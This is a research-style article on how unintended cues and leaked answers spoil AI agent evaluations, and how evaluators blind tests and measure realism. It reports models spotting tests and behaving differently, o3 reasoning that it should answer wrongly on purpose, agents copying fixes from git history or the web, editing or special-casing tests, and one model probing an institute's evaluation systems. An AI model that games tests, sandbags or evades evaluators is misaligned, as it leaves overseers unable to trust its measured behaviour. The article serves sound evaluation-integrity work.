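# Unintended cues and confounds in AI agent evaluations, and what to do with invalidated runs

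## How a directory name spoiled an experiment, and the terms needed to say why

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. Developers, security firms and government institutes evaluate agents by setting them tasks in a prepared computer environment and scoring the results. Some evaluations test capability, such as whether the agent can repair a bug, and others test behaviour, such as whether it will help to hide a crime if someone tells it to. In both, the agent may find something in the environment that changes its conduct in ways the evaluator didn't plan. A file path may reveal that the task is a test, or a leftover file may contain the solution. The score then measures something other than what the evaluator intended.

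Shane Schisler, an engineer at the software security company Contrast Security, describes a small case of this in *Contaminated by Design*. The company was testing a pipeline of agents in which a panel of reviewers looked for security flaws in code, a coordinator assessed their findings, and an implementer made the repairs. The code had a known server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests it should not, for instance to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. All three security reviewers independently flagged the flaw, rated it critical and wrote out a concrete attack, but the implementer did not fix it.

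The coordinator's written reasoning showed that it had overruled the reviewers because it took the flaw to be "intentional per the spec and per the research purpose of the repository". It was working in a directory whose path began with /repo-staging/vulnfactory/, and "vulnfactory" was the company's name for an internal research project on vulnerabilities that agents produce. The coordinator had correctly concluded that it was in a research test but misunderstood what the researchers wanted. The team changed "vulnfactory" to "work" in the path. In later runs, the coordinator let the reviewers' findings through and the implementer fixed the flaw.

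This is one company's account of its own test, and it gives no run counts. An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so if the company did only a run or two before and after the change, luck could account for the difference. The coordinator also appealed to "the spec", and the company does not say whether the specification gave it any reason to. Still, the coordinator gave the research purpose as a reason for its decision, and the company reports no other change before the failure went away. The path probably mattered, but how often it would have mattered is unknown.

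### The parts of an evaluation

Some terms, with the Contrast Security test as the example:

- The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loops wrapped around a model to make it an agent. Here it included the division of labour between reviewers, coordinator and implementer.
- The environment is everything the agent can observe or change: files, services, network, simulated people. The word "vulnfactory" was part of the environment, though nobody on the team had thought of it that way.
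- The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader.
- A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and the transcript is its record: instructions, reasoning where available, tool calls, tool output and final answer.
- The grader is the test, rule or model that turns a run into a score. For a repair task it could be a script that tries the attack again.

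Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness". The guide also points out that a score reflects the model and the scaffold working together, which is easy to forget when reading a leaderboard.

A grader would have correctly marked the "vulnfactory" run as a failure, since the flaw was still there. But the evaluator wants to look beyond this one webhook handler and use the score to support a claim about the system ("it cannot be relied on to fix critical flaws"), then use that claim to make a decision ("keep it away from production code"). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, treat these as separate inferences, each of which can fail on its own.

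An evaluation has internal validity if agents that score high have the ability being tested and agents that score low lack it. It has external validity if the ability it measures carries over to real work. The "vulnfactory" run lacked internal validity because agents that could find and fix the flaw received a failing result. Using neutral paths might fix that, but the test could still have poor external validity if all its targets were tiny programs with no users and the deployed system had to work on large, old codebases.

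Whether a fault threatens internal or external validity depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues' example is a token budget (a cap on how much text the agent may process) that cuts an agent off early. If the evaluator claims to measure general skill at cyberattacks, the cap damages internal validity. If the claim is only about this model with this scaffold and this budget, the measurement is sound, and the doubt is about how far it generalises. Even careful evaluators label the same fault differently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, classes agents looking up answers as a problem of external validity, while Kirgis and colleagues class it as one of internal validity. The label matters little once the evaluator has written down the exact claim.

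### Cues, confounds and invalidated runs

A cue is information in the environment that nobody placed there for the agent and that can change what the agent does. A confound is a feature of the setup that offers another possible explanation of the result. "Vulnfactory" was both, but one can occur without the other. If an agent reads a suggestive file name and behaves exactly as it would have anyway, the cue is not a confound. A missing software package is a confound if it can explain a failure, even when it gives the agent no information about the test.

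Confounds are hard to remove by asking the model about them, because the question can itself be a cue. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether agents would cover up fraud and violent crime. To find out whether models that refused had done so because they recognised a test, the researchers queried four models ten more times each, with an added sentence telling the model to say whether it was in an evaluation or in deployment. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently answered that it was in an evaluation, and GPT 5.2 did so in seven of the ten runs. But the transcripts contained evidence that the models took the added sentence as a sign of a test. The researchers therefore could not apply the answers to the original runs, and they state that they cannot tell why the models behaved well.

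An invalidated run is one that no longer supports the claim it was meant to support, because of a fault in the setup or an unintended route to the score. A run can therefore be invalid for one claim and still support another. The "vulnfactory" run is useless as evidence about whether the pipeline repairs flaws in production code, but it is decent evidence that a coordinating agent can act on a path name. Calling a run invalidated also doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. NIST sets aside whether a model broke an explicit rule or should have known better, reasoning that only the evaluator's intent matters for measurement. Contrast Security places the fault in its own setup, since the coordinator had done what its prompt asked.

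### Three ways a setup can mislead

A setup can reveal that the task is a test, it can give away the answer, or it can break or misdescribe the task. The distinction is worth making because the resulting errors tend to point in different directions. (The categories overlap. "Vulnfactory" revealed a test and, through that, misled the coordinator about the job.)

A setup that reveals the test can shift the result in either direction. Evaluation awareness is when the target, the model under evaluation, recognises that it is being tested. The familiar worry is that such a model behaves better than it otherwise would. Ram Bharadwaj, summarising work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that newer open-weight models say more often that they are in a test and that this inflates their measured safety. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment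 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to "fake or suspicious content". The model then voiced much less suspicion of a test, and its misaligned behaviour increased. This is what one would expect if suspicion had been holding bad behaviour down, but it is only suggestive, because suppressing a feature may disturb a model in other ways too.

A model that believes it is being tested can also score lower on capability or behave worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a strong result on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it should answer incorrectly on purpose. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments*, a Claude model on the real internet took the calendar date, 2026, as a sign that it was in a simulation, and went ahead with an action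 it had just judged to be wrong. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) raises the possibility that bad conduct in openly fictional test scenarios is compliance with an implied request to play a role. So an evaluator who learns that a model recognised the test does not yet know which way to correct the result.

A model's recognition of a test may also not appear in the transcript. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary user conversations. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet a second model that read the written outputs found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them, and the two measures barely correlated across prompts. Benchmark questions and user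 chats differ in style as well as purpose, so the classifier may be detecting something less than full awareness of a test. Even so, Contrast Security was lucky that its coordinator wrote down its reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs so often stated awareness of being tested.

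A setup that gives away answers raises scores, because a leaked answer can turn a failure into a pass and will rarely do the reverse. NIST found such a leak in its own tests on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string. The agents could open a configuration file that contained the string for one puzzle. Agents can also find answers online. NIST relays a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that models did about 15% worse once they could no longer reach Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks together with their answers. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate material on the same site. A gap in the grader also inflates scores. NIST describes a task in which GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. The grader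 checked only whether the server was down.

A test-time leak is different from training contamination, in which the model's training data included benchmark questions or answers. NIST points out that a test-time leak can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so cannot have been in its training data. One published answer can cause both problems. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent's searches can find them. An agent that looks up an answer usually does so through a tool call, which the transcript records and which a change to the environment can prevent. An answer learned in training leaves no such record, and changing the environment can't remove it from the model.

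When the setup breaks or misdescribes the task, scores usually go down, because the agent fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. Kirgis and colleagues checked the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty: nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the share that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. That implies an average of under 2% on the removed tasks. But the search for faults began with tasks that almost no agent could solve, and removing such tasks raises a score whether they are faulty or merely hard. The evidence that the tasks were faulty is therefore the manual check of each one, not the higher score. A separate review by Amazon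 researchers flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them the same.

However, a fault may affect one model more than another. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a comparison in which a newer model seemed much better than an older one. The newer model habitually added limits to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After an engineer repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. A false description of the environment can also distort behaviour without changing the score. The Claude incident above was one of four that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines. In all four, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, when in fact it did.

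### Why agents are more exposed

A question-answering test consists of a prompt, a response and a grading rule. The evaluator can read the whole prompt beforehand and know exactly what information the test supplies. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator supplies a starting point and the agent decides what to read next. Kirgis and colleagues describe runs that range from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps, with each step's output feeding into the next. The word "vulnfactory" reached the coordinator through file paths that the tools printed, not through a prompt, and an error message or a commit note could also have contained it. Longer runs make the problem worse, because a mistaken early inference can guide everything the agent does afterwards.

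Tools add another risk, because an agent that can write and execute code can do nearly anything the environment permits, including getting a passing grade in many ways the designer did not think of. Stronger agents find more of these ways. In 2025, NIST searched the Cybench transcripts of eleven models for solutions taken from the web. Only o3, with one instance, and GPT-5, with three, had succeeded that way, and both were among the most capable models in the group. These counts are small, but NIST also cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. An environment that seemed free of leaks when tested with an older model therefore has to be checked again with a newer one.

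## Removing cues that tell the agent it is in a test

After its "vulnfactory" test, Contrast Security advised evaluators to look for such cues before an experiment begins. It calls this blinding, a term from clinical trials, in which patients do not know whether they are getting the drug or the placebo. Blinding an agent means removing from its environment anything from which it could learn that it is in a test, or what the test is about.

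Whether an evaluator can remove a cue depends on what makes the model suspicious. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish test awareness caused by the environment from test awareness caused by the task. If a tool returns obviously invented output, the evaluator can make the output more realistic. But testing whether a model would sabotage research into its own replacement requires giving it that research to do, which may make the model suspicious however realistic the environment is.

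### Where the cues are

Most of the cues on Contrast Security's list are names and stray text. Researchers have found other cues through Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing how models behave. In Petri, one model, the auditor, follows a short written scenario, playing the user and making up the results of the target model's tool calls. An auditor that has to improvise a whole company often makes it too generic or too convenient. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes revisions to the scenarios that address this, such as more specific names and temptations that appear later and are less obvious.

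| Channel | What the agent sees | How to neutralise it |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | A folder named after the research project, repeated in file listings and errors | Use a name such as "work", "repo" or "target" |
| Repository and host names | "cve-2023-12345-reproduction", or targets numbered vulnerable-app-001 to vulnerable-app-050 | Give real repositories an alias and synthetic targets meaningless names |
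| Environment variables | A variable that names the benchmark | Rename or unset it before the run |
| Commit messages | A note recording when somebody added the flaw | Rewrite the history, or start from a commit older than the experiment |
| Error text | Traces that contain the harness's own folder and function names | Filter or rename them |
| Placeholder data | Generic people, companies and places | Use specific and varied names and locations |
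| Implausible dates | A system date that contradicts the scenario or the files | Make the clock, file times and log entries agree |
| Thin codebases | A very short program, or a feature that nobody uses | Start from a real codebase |
| High-stakes plots | A crisis and a convenient way to misbehave, close together | Put the opportunity later, among ordinary work; some of the cue will remain |

Some cues come from the scaffold, and the evaluator may never have seen them. Coding scaffolds such as Claude Code automatically insert the working directory, operating system and date into the conversation. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* describes an add-on that finds these insertions by pattern matching, so that the auditor can replace a line like "Working directory: /root" before the target reads it. Even a correct date can be a cue, as it was for the Claude model that took the real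 year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation.

The form of a request can also be a cue. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use. Its reasoning relied largely on exam-style questions and on requests to produce a file called solution.py. The file name is easy to change, but rewriting an exam question as something a colleague might ask takes more work.

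Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 environments for studying why models misbehave, describe a number-guessing game whose source code contained the path to a file with the answer. Some models opened the file. No competent evaluator would leave the path there by accident, so a model could reasonably take it for part of the puzzle, and opening the file may not have been cheating. To check for realism, they ask whether a reasonable person would believe that the situation could happen. They also ask whether the environment contains both a bad action and a ready-made justification for it, because a model that then acts badly may only be following the suggestion.

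### The blinding procedure

Contrast Security recommends neutral directories, neutral target names and an audit of tool output. In working order, with a trial run to make the audit possible, the procedure is:

1. Rename the directories, files, hosts and environment variables, using words that carry no information about the experiment.
2. Give an alias to every repository or target whose real name is informative.
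3. Do a trial run and save everything the agent can observe, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool output, error messages and any text that the scaffold inserts.
4. Redact or replace whatever points to a test. A replacement is usually better, since a blank where a name should be is itself odd.
5. Repeat the trial run, because the agent may take another route and open files it ignored the first time.

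For the third step, the harness's own log may be incomplete. Souly and colleagues put a proxy between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers to inspect the actual requests. They wanted to copy the scaffold, but an evaluator can use the same method to see exactly what text reaches the model.

Software can do part of the search for cues. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), an experiment on how agents switch between groups of tools, scanned every user message for words tied to one group and screened the tool descriptions for comparative wording. Such scans catch words known in advance, including those that reveal the hypothesis without mentioning a test, but they miss cues that don't depend on wording, such as a codebase that is too tidy.

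For the less obvious cases, Petri 2.0 uses a classifier model that checks each message or tool result the auditor proposes and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. On Claude models, the median reduction in the rate of stated evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with better-written scenarios alone, and 47.3% with both. These reductions are relative, so about half of the stated awareness remained even with both.

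Blinding can also remove what the evaluator wanted to test. After the changes, several targets took less unprompted initiative, and Anthropic read transcripts to find out why. The likely explanation was that the planted opportunities to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, so some targets missed or ignored them. If misbehaviour falls after blinding, the evaluator should first check that the target saw the opportunity.

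### Measuring realism

The simplest measure is stated evaluation awareness, which is how often the target writes, in its reasoning or its answers, that it may be in a test. Measuring this takes little effort, and the target's own words may identify the cue. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses the measure but warns that a target's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. Souly and colleagues recorded no stated awareness for GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

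Searching for keywords adds errors of its own. *Instrumental Choices* searched 1,680 runs for words such as "evaluator" and "simulation", and most hits were ordinary task language, such as a remark about a simulated service. In the tool-switching experiment, explicit references to a test appeared in 37 of 44,240 reasoning items from one model and in none of 35,095 from another. The researchers take this as little evidence that the models recognised the setting, though the counts show only that the models rarely mentioned a test.

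Another approach is to show a finished transcript to a judge and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The judge sometimes rated real coding sessions as tests with high confidence, and its scores clustered around a few values. A low rating for an evaluation transcript therefore means little without the same judge's ratings of real transcripts for comparison.

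After-the-fact ratings also depend on which question the judge is asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked each judge several questions about the same transcripts. On two sets of benchmark tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never recognised a test when asked about the motive for the interaction, but nearly always did when asked about its origin. Because the question itself might raise suspicion, Li and colleagues score only how well the judge ranks tests above real use. If suspicion rises equally for every transcript, the ranking stays the same.

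The realism win rate, which Kissane and colleagues prefer, replaces the rating with a comparison. The judge sees one evaluation transcript and one real deployment transcript, and has to say which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it takes the evaluation transcript for the real one. For an evaluation transcript $e$ and real transcripts $d_1, \dots, d_N$,

$$W(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge ranks } e \text{ as more realistic than } d_i].$$

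A judge that can't tell them apart gives a win rate of about 50%, and a judge that always spots the evaluation gives 0%. Because the judge must choose one of the two, a tendency to suspect everything no longer affects the score. Kissane and colleagues also found that the win rate varied more smoothly than the ratings, which makes it easier to see whether a small change to an environment helped.

The main weakness of a paired comparison is that it depends on the real transcripts. If these are all routine coding sessions, the judge can succeed by always calling the more dramatic transcript a test. The model that produced them also matters. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six, every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. The model that produced the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have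 accounted for none. Li and colleagues measured this with single-transcript questions, but a paired comparison could have the same bias. They recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family.

A win rate above 50% means the judge usually rates simulated conversations as more realistic than real ones, which is a reason to doubt the judge. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) reports a win rate of 66% for ordinary Petri audits with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

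A low win rate also does not prove that the target noticed anything during the run, because a judge told to look for signs of a test will find more of them than a model busy with a task. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat stated awareness as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and detection on request as nearer to an upper bound, which assumes that the judge answers honestly.

### Real prompts, tools and code

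In a March 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to test the simple remedy of letting the Petri auditor copy from real material. They wrote five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means getting a test to pass by tampering with it. In each, the target had to fix a bug and make a failing test pass, and the user had asked it to leave the tests alone. The test contained a condition that no fix could satisfy. They ran 50 audits with each version of the auditor, 10 per scenario, and compared every audit with 25 real coding transcripts from the first author's use of Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

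The standard auditor's average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Providing only the prompts and tool definitions also raised the win rate substantially. The target's cheating rate did not change significantly.

The judge's reasoning suggests why the material helped. In a separate analysis of one scenario, the judge called audits "too clean" much less often when they used real material, but complained slightly more often about inconsistent tool results, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. Codebases less closely related to the scenario worked almost as well, though the auditor was more likely to ignore them and invent its own.

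The increase from 4.6% to 32.8% is large, but the judge still picked out the audit in about two thirds of the pairs. The comparison transcripts came from one person and had lower stakes than a typical audit. In chat tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), giving the auditor real user messages as examples did not help substantially.

### When the task itself is the cue

Real prompts and tools helped little in a scenario about shutdown. The target, Claude Sonnet 4, worked through small coding tasks until it received an alert that a script would terminate it and a newer model would replace it. The target could edit the script. Even with the real prompts and tools, the win rate was near 0%. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the scenario so that the alert came at the end of an ordinary tool result, well into a long research project. The win rate rose to 15.0% without the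 real prompts and tools and 19.3% with them, so the original plot had been the main obstacle.

(The 19.3% is not directly comparable with the 32.8% from the reward-hacking audits. For the shutdown scenario the real transcripts were a mixture of 10 coding sessions, 10 chats with harmful requests and 10 chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.)

Souly and colleagues separated the two causes more directly. They built a scaffold modelled on Claude Code and ran it on scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage and on ordinary tasks summarised from their own institute's coding sessions. When Claude models had to pick the evaluation out of a pair, they performed close to chance on the ordinary tasks; the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, and their reasoning often cited the high stakes. An earlier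 post, *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, reports a similar difficulty. Rewriting the prompts had little success, because evaluations often combine conflicting goals with outside pressure in a short prompt, which rarely happens in real life.

Such awareness may not always be a fault. Souly and colleagues argue that if deployment contains the same tasks, the model will be suspicious there too, so the evaluation remains representative. There is some evidence that models do mistake real use for a test. Sonnet 4.5 consistently judged real chats with harmful requests to be less realistic than real coding sessions. When Kissane and colleagues gave such real requests to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the models said they suspected a test about 1% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detector classified 5.38% of production conversations as evaluations, many of them apparently from users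 trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The sensible target for blinding is therefore the rate at which models suspect a test in deployment, which is above zero. That rate can't be measured for tasks that models are not yet given in deployment, because there are no real transcripts to measure it from. One such task is retraining the model's own successor. A model that is asked to do this, and notices that it could sabotage the work, has good reason to suspect a test.

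### Evaluations built from deployment

Much of the work in 2026 tries to start from real use instead of imitating it. Dish, the add-on that rewrites scaffold insertions, runs the target inside its real coding scaffold while the auditor simulates the world outside it. Anthropic announced Dish with the third version of Petri. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish together with a method they call critique refinement. Before each step, the auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the target criticises each version over two rounds and chooses the one that looks most like deployment.

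The win rates below use the target model as its own judge. The critique-refinement results cover 149 general scenarios, and the Dish results cover 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which are rewordings of the other 12.

| Target | General: standard Petri | General: critique refinement | Coding: standard Petri | Coding: Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
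| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods help, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identify the audit in more than nine pairs out of ten. The Dish improvements are statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and Dish did not reduce stated awareness. Critique refinement did reduce it, but also pulled audits away from their purpose. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Critique refinement also lets the model under test influence its own test, which would be a problem if the model were trying to pass, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of that.

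They also had the auditor re-create 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message, so that the task itself could not reveal the test. Neither method on its own reached 20% with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. This is far from the near-chance results that Souly and colleagues got with older models, although the real sessions and scaffolds were different. Newer models are probably better at detecting simulated surroundings. In each of the three commercial model families that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was the best at telling tests from real use.

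Williams and colleagues avoid most of the simulation by using real ChatGPT conversations. They remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. The GPT-5.2 detector classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests. For the regenerated conversations, the rates on this and two related measures of awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

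This is harder to do with agents, because the next step may depend on files and services that have since changed, and developers don't want an unreleased model to act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tool results for internal coding sessions. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance, against 11.6% without these aids. However, the judge compared only the final turn of each session, after a shared and genuine beginning, and a fully simulated session would be a harder test.

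The method needs logs that only developers have, although Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts of misbehaviour from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They tried this only for chat. Real conversations also seldom contain the situations that evaluators most want to test. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, so evaluators still have to construct the scenario, and the model may recognise it as a test.

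## Closing off answers left within the agent's reach

An agent may take a test for ordinary work and still get a meaningless score because it found the answer instead of working it out. In 2026, a training run of Laguna M.1, a model from the coding-model developer Poolside, improved its score on SWE-Bench Pro by 20% over one weekend. The benchmark tests repairs to real software projects, and the new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much bigger models. The evaluation team became suspicious because its results on other benchmarks had not jumped. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, trace the problem to the projects' version histories, which were still in the agent's container (the closed-off file system it worked in). The agent was looking up the later change that fixed each bug in those histories.

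Adams and colleagues do not report a score from after the repair, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the leak. Agents still looked up answers after the repair. They searched GitHub, where most of these projects are public, and when the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried other parts of the web. Closing one source of leaked answers usually does not close the others.

### Version history

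Developers build benchmarks like SWE-Bench Pro from bugs already fixed in public projects. They copy each project and reset its files to just before the fix. But git, which records a project's changes, also keeps the later ones, up to the day of the copy. An agent that searches this history for the function it has to repair may find the fix.

Poolside's remedy was to delete everything in the record outside the current branch, which is the line of changes leading up to the starting point. The deletion has to include tags, which are labels for particular versions, because a tag can still lead to the fix. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the other branches had been removed but the tags remained. SWE-PolyBench's published containers had no leak, but an evaluator who rebuilt them with the benchmark's own code would bring it back. The history before the starting point can stay, since developers consult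 it to understand a codebase and a project without it might look like a test.

The effect of this leak varies between models and benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by the company Datacurve, which attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro to the git history. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own runs of the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified for the same leak and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes opened later changes, but never the one that fixed the bug it was working on.

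### Solution files and scoring code

A harness needs the right answer to grade a run, and storing the answer next to the task is convenient. This is probably how a secret string ended up in a configuration file in CAISI's Cybench tests. People who build a task may also leave behind their own solution or the files they made while checking it.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends deleting such files and cleaning the configuration. Keeping the answer and the grader on another machine and copying into the container only what the agent needs is safer still, because a deletion list covers only the files someone remembered to list.

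A separate machine also needs protection from the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the institute had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

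An agent may be able to change the scoring code or read it. CAISI's *Background* relays a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that agents modified the tests or obtained the reference answer used to check their work. Changing the tests is the easier problem to fix. SWE-bench Verified restores the test files before grading, so the edits CAISI saw five models make never affected a score.

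Restoring the files doesn't stop an agent from reading them. If it can see which values a test expects, it can write code that returns those values and does nothing else. CAISI found five SWE-bench Verified tasks, out of 498, that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed by removing checks from the code or adding special handling for the test cases. Hiding every test would prevent some of this, but programmers normally have tests to run, and an agent without them would face a different job. CAISI suggests a compromise in which the agent sees some tests and the grader adds others that check different values. (Automated scanners can look for openings of this kind before the real runs.)

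### Write-ups, later versions and hosted copies

Cybench takes its puzzles from past hacking competitions. After a competition, entrants and organisers often publish walkthroughs, some of which print the secret string. The agents in CAISI's logs fetched these pages without a special search tool, using the command line and Python tools meant for solving the puzzle.

The answer to a software repair task is usually in a newer version of the same program. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the packages a task required. In two of the 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a later version of the code and copied the fix. It could get the code from GitHub or by having the package installer fetch the newest release, so an evaluator who blocks only GitHub leaves the answer within reach.

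Poolside found that even blocking GitHub was awkward, because the software that prepared the container and graded the result also needed it, and agents had good reasons to read the source code of other packages there. The block did help with benchmarks in the SWE-bench family, but some agents then searched web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Not all of these searches succeeded.

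Agents can also find answers in online copies of the benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a study in which search agents found the correct answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. The usual remedy is a blocklist of sites that the agent's search and page-fetching tools may not return. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Anthropic also had another model flag transcripts in which the agent seemed to have found the answer on a page about the exam, checked these by hand, and marked the answers in confirmed cases wrong. Less than two weeks after publishing a score of 53.1%, Anthropic corrected it to 53.0% because a better detector had found three more cases.

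Anthropic made a similar correction for BrowseComp, whose answers have also leaked onto the web. The improved detector flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions (0.87%) when Opus 4.6 worked as a team of agents, and three (0.24%) in the best run with a single agent. The two rates may not be comparable, because the three single-agent cases are only those that an earlier detector had missed. The difference may also arise because a team makes more searches, which gives it more chances to find a leaked answer.

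For the team, Anthropic extended its blocklist and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. For the single agent, it marked the three answers wrong without rerunning the questions. Both scores fell by 0.24 percentage points, but only the rerun shows what the agents could do without the leak. Since the team answered most of the 11 questions correctly again, finding a leaked answer is weak evidence that an agent needed it.

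### How often agents take the answer

Estimates of how common this is differ enormously, even on one benchmark, partly because of how "cheating" is defined. NIST defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, successful cheating accounted for 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs (four cases, which implies roughly 1,300 logs in total) and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs (counting only look-ups of newer code). NIST calls these percentages lower bounds because its search tool may have missed some cases.

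Kouremetis and colleagues, from the security company Dreadnode, report far more. They ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The agents had a command line, Python and dedicated tools for searching and reading the web. A judge model read every transcript, and a program searched for telltale patterns. Where the two disagreed, the judge looked again, and a human reviewer settled any remaining disagreements.

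The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The "standard" prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer online or in the surrounding files. The "severe" prompt listed the forbidden actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
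| Passed | 210 (41.5%) | 204 (42.2%) | 185 (36.6%) |
| Passed with no sign of cheating | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Passed with signs of cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs with a web look-up | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with a search of the agent's own container for answers | 15 | 29 | 20 |

(The standard condition has fewer runs because one model, Grok 4.20, mostly stopped without doing anything, and the researchers excluded it.)

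At baseline, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no tasks. Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Kouremetis (2026), the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, the runs used the company's own platform, which it sells. The company would gain if customers came to distrust ordinary benchmark scores. However, the paper gives its definitions and its counts for each model and task, so readers can check what the headline figures mean.

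Dreadnode's 37.1% and CAISI's 0.3% have different denominators. CAISI divides by all logs, including failures, while Dreadnode divides by passes. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's figure is 78 out of 506, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's.

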